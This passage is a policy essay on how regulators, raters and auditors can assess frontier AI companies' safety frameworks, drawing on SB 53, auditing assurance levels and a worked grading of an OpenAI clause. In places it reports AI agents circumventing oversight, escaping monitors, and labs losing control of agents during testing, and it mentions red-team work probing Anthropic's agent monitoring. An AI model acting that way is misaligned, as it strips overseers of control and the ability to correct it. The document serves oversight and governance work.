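A rule-based duty requires a company to take specified steps, such as publishing a framework that covers ten matters, while a goal-based duty requires it to achieve an outcome, such as keeping catastrophic risk acceptable. Under a goal-based duty, the company chooses the steps and must show that they work.

The best argument for goal-based duties is that a company can't satisfy them just by adding a sentence to its framework. They also apply to dangers that nobody anticipated when the law was written. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This rule would probably help, but it responds to a failure that has already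 happened, whereas a general duty to contain dangerous models would have applied in July.

SB 53 already requires frameworks to describe how companies manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. A company can describe its monitoring well enough to satisfy this item even if its monitors can miss an escape. Under a goal-based duty, the regulator would have to ask whether the monitors work.

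To enforce a goal-based duty, a regulator needs staff who can tell whether a test underestimates a model's capabilities or whether a monitor would detect an attack. Such staff are scarce. Goal-based duties are also less predictable for companies, which may not know whether they have done enough until the regulator decides. A regulator that lacks expertise may accept any long and well-organised safety argument. It would then be running an expensive check that the company had written one.

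In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended combining the two approaches. The state would set mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed private organisations would turn the standards into tests, assess companies continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would need fewer technical experts of its own, but it would still need enough to recognise when an auditor is doing a bad job.

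It would also have to protect the auditors' independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee telling a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The agency's expert advisers suggest that the state revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence and consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

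These recommendations are not binding. In late November, Governor Gavin Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). But some of the institutions already have a legal basis in two recently signed laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

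### What a public document cannot show

Outsiders could see without access to xAI that it had released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its commitment to share test results. But they could not tell from the missing card whether the company had tested the model thoroughly and kept the results private, run only some of its planned tests, or run none. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, but outsiders could not distinguish them by checking xAI's framework for listed elements or by grading its quality.

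Since January 2026, SB 53 has made this kind of lapse easier to punish. Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement before or when they release a new frontier model. A regulator can prove that a report is missing almost as easily as that a framework lacks an element. Grok 4 came out before the law took effect, but even if xAI had published such a summary, readers would still have had to trust its account of the tests.

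*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why that trust is hard to justify. Public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test. It also rarely shows whether the conclusions apply beyond them, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of this information is confidential for good reasons, so asking companies to publish everything would not be sensible.

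Xinhua reports that, according to a complaint against OpenAI, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If these figures are right, a rater who relied on public disclosures would have known of about a third of the incidents.

Legal powers do not guarantee that a regulator gets the evidence it needs. Bonta says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A regulator that relies on investigations may therefore wait a long time for evidence about a model the company is already using.

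### What auditors with inside access could verify

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and judge their practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would have access to non-public material such as model internals, training details, governance records and staff interviews. In the Grok 4 case, they could have looked for the test results, checked when the tests took place, and asked who approved the release and what that person had seen.

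Auditors' access determines how much confidence an audit can give. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, and an audit report that doesn't state its level is easy to overrate. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and consider it a suitable starting point for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a careful auditor today could miss something that a company was determined to hide.

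Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's and usually work in the company's offices. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The assessment found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which a grader could not have found by reading Anthropic's framework.

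METR's investigation at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another research organisation, was more limited. The evaluators worked onsite for six days in July and August, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators therefore need more than onsite access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that they have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request.

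Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Illinois's annual audits may be frequent enough to check governance, which changes slowly, but they could easily miss a new model that agents begin using internally between audits.

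Companies understandably worry that an evaluator with this much access may see trade secrets by accident or discover misconduct that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take offsite, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. The company could redact sensitive details from the report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected the conclusions, to prevent the company from hiding a bad result by calling it confidential.

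The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. This is encouraging, but a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when an evaluator becomes inconvenient. An auditor can also do excellent work on too narrow a question. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

### A staged procedure for one clause

An assessor can combine these methods in six stages: checking for listed elements, testing whether each clause can be breached, grading its quality, comparing versions, looking for evidence of practice, and reporting each result separately. Charnock and colleagues quote a clause from OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework that could be assessed this way: "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models". Anthropic and Google DeepMind similarly qualify their own clauses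 on external evaluation with "as appropriate".

The element check is an entry condition, so a framework that lacks a required element fails, however good the writing elsewhere. SB 53's item on third parties has two parts, the assessment of catastrophic risks and the assessment of mitigations against them. OpenAI's sentence satisfies the first part, at least under a loose rule. But it refers only to evaluating models, so the assessor should look for another passage about safeguards before ticking the second.

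The assessor then tries to describe a breach. OpenAI would break this promise if it released a model without outside evaluation when an evaluator was available and the evaluation was feasible. So a breach is possible, but outsiders would struggle to prove one. OpenAI also largely controls what is feasible, because it sets the release date and decides how much access evaluators get. If it offered them a model two days before release, they might have to decline. The promise doesn't cover when the evaluation has to take place or what OpenAI must do if the result is bad.

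To grade the sentence, the assessor can use GovAI's criterion of external scrutiny. Outside testing of a model is useful for both expert review and audits of the framework, but does not amount to either. The sentence therefore deserves an E by itself, although other passages could raise the grade for the framework as a whole. An invented replacement would do better:

> At least 30 days before we release a model above our High threshold, an outside organisation will test the model and its safeguards and check whether we have followed this framework. It will publish its findings, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. If no qualified organisation is available, we will delay the release.

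This deserves a C because it covers implementation and gives the evaluators enough time to do some work. It would deserve a B if the organisation also reviewed whether the thresholds were low enough. But if OpenAI's thresholds earned a D for effectiveness, the cap would limit the framework's overall grade to D.

The assessor next compares the clause with earlier and later versions. Removing "when available and feasible" would make OpenAI's promise firmer, while changing "will" to "may" would nearly eliminate it. SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification for such changes, but OpenAI's wording dates from 2025, before that requirement took effect. The comparison should also include safety reports, because OpenAI clarified a disputed clause in its GPT-5.3-Codex report without changing the framework's text.

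For evidence of practice, the assessor can begin with published evaluations, which show that outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models before release. To find out whether the company arranges such testing whenever feasible, the assessor would need a list of all its models, including those it only uses internally, and the reason each untested model had no outside evaluation. A rater can ask for this list, but an auditor with adequate access can also check that it is complete.

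The report on this clause should contain five short findings:

- OpenAI mentions outside evaluation of its models, and the assessor has looked separately for a passage on safeguards.
- A breach is possible, but outsiders could hardly ever prove it.
- The sentence gets an E for external scrutiny.
- The assessor lists any changes in wording, with the company's reasons.
- OpenAI has used outside evaluators, but public evidence does not show whether it has done so whenever feasible.

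A single score would hide the last finding, which is the one an auditor most needs to follow up.

Regulators, raters and auditors can each complete different stages:

| Stage | Regulator | Outside rater | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breach test | Yes, and can ask the company what a clause means | Yes, from the text | Yes, and can compare the text with how staff apply it |
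| Grade, with a cap for effectiveness | Only with expert staff, and a legal standard if it wants to impose a penalty | Yes, but provisionally | Yes, if the audit covers effectiveness |
| Version comparison | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes old versions | Yes, including internal procedures |
| Evidence of practice | Partly, through reports, whistleblowers and investigations | Only what is public | Yes, within the access agreed |
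| Separate reporting | Yes, subject to confidentiality | Yes | Yes, if the contract protects the right to publish |

Regulators should start with the element check and the breach test, because companies can verify the findings and courts can understand them. Regulators can then use the results to decide where to investigate. To enforce quality as well, they need either a legal standard that experts can apply consistently or the power to require an assessment from someone qualified.

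Outside raters are best placed to grade quality. They do not have to persuade a judge, so they can call a lawful threshold dangerously high and explain why. They can also compare companies and publish quickly when one weakens a clause in its framework. But they should describe their grades as judgements of what a company has published, and treat a missing model card or a reported incident as a reason to ask for evidence.

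Auditors are the only one of the three groups that can routinely check a company's practices from the inside. They should spend most of their time on records, systems and interviews, since others can check the framework's wording with less effort. The scope of the audit limits what the report can grade. If an auditor in Illinois examines only compliance, the report should leave the effectiveness grade blank, so that readers don't assume a company kept risk acceptable because it followed its framework.
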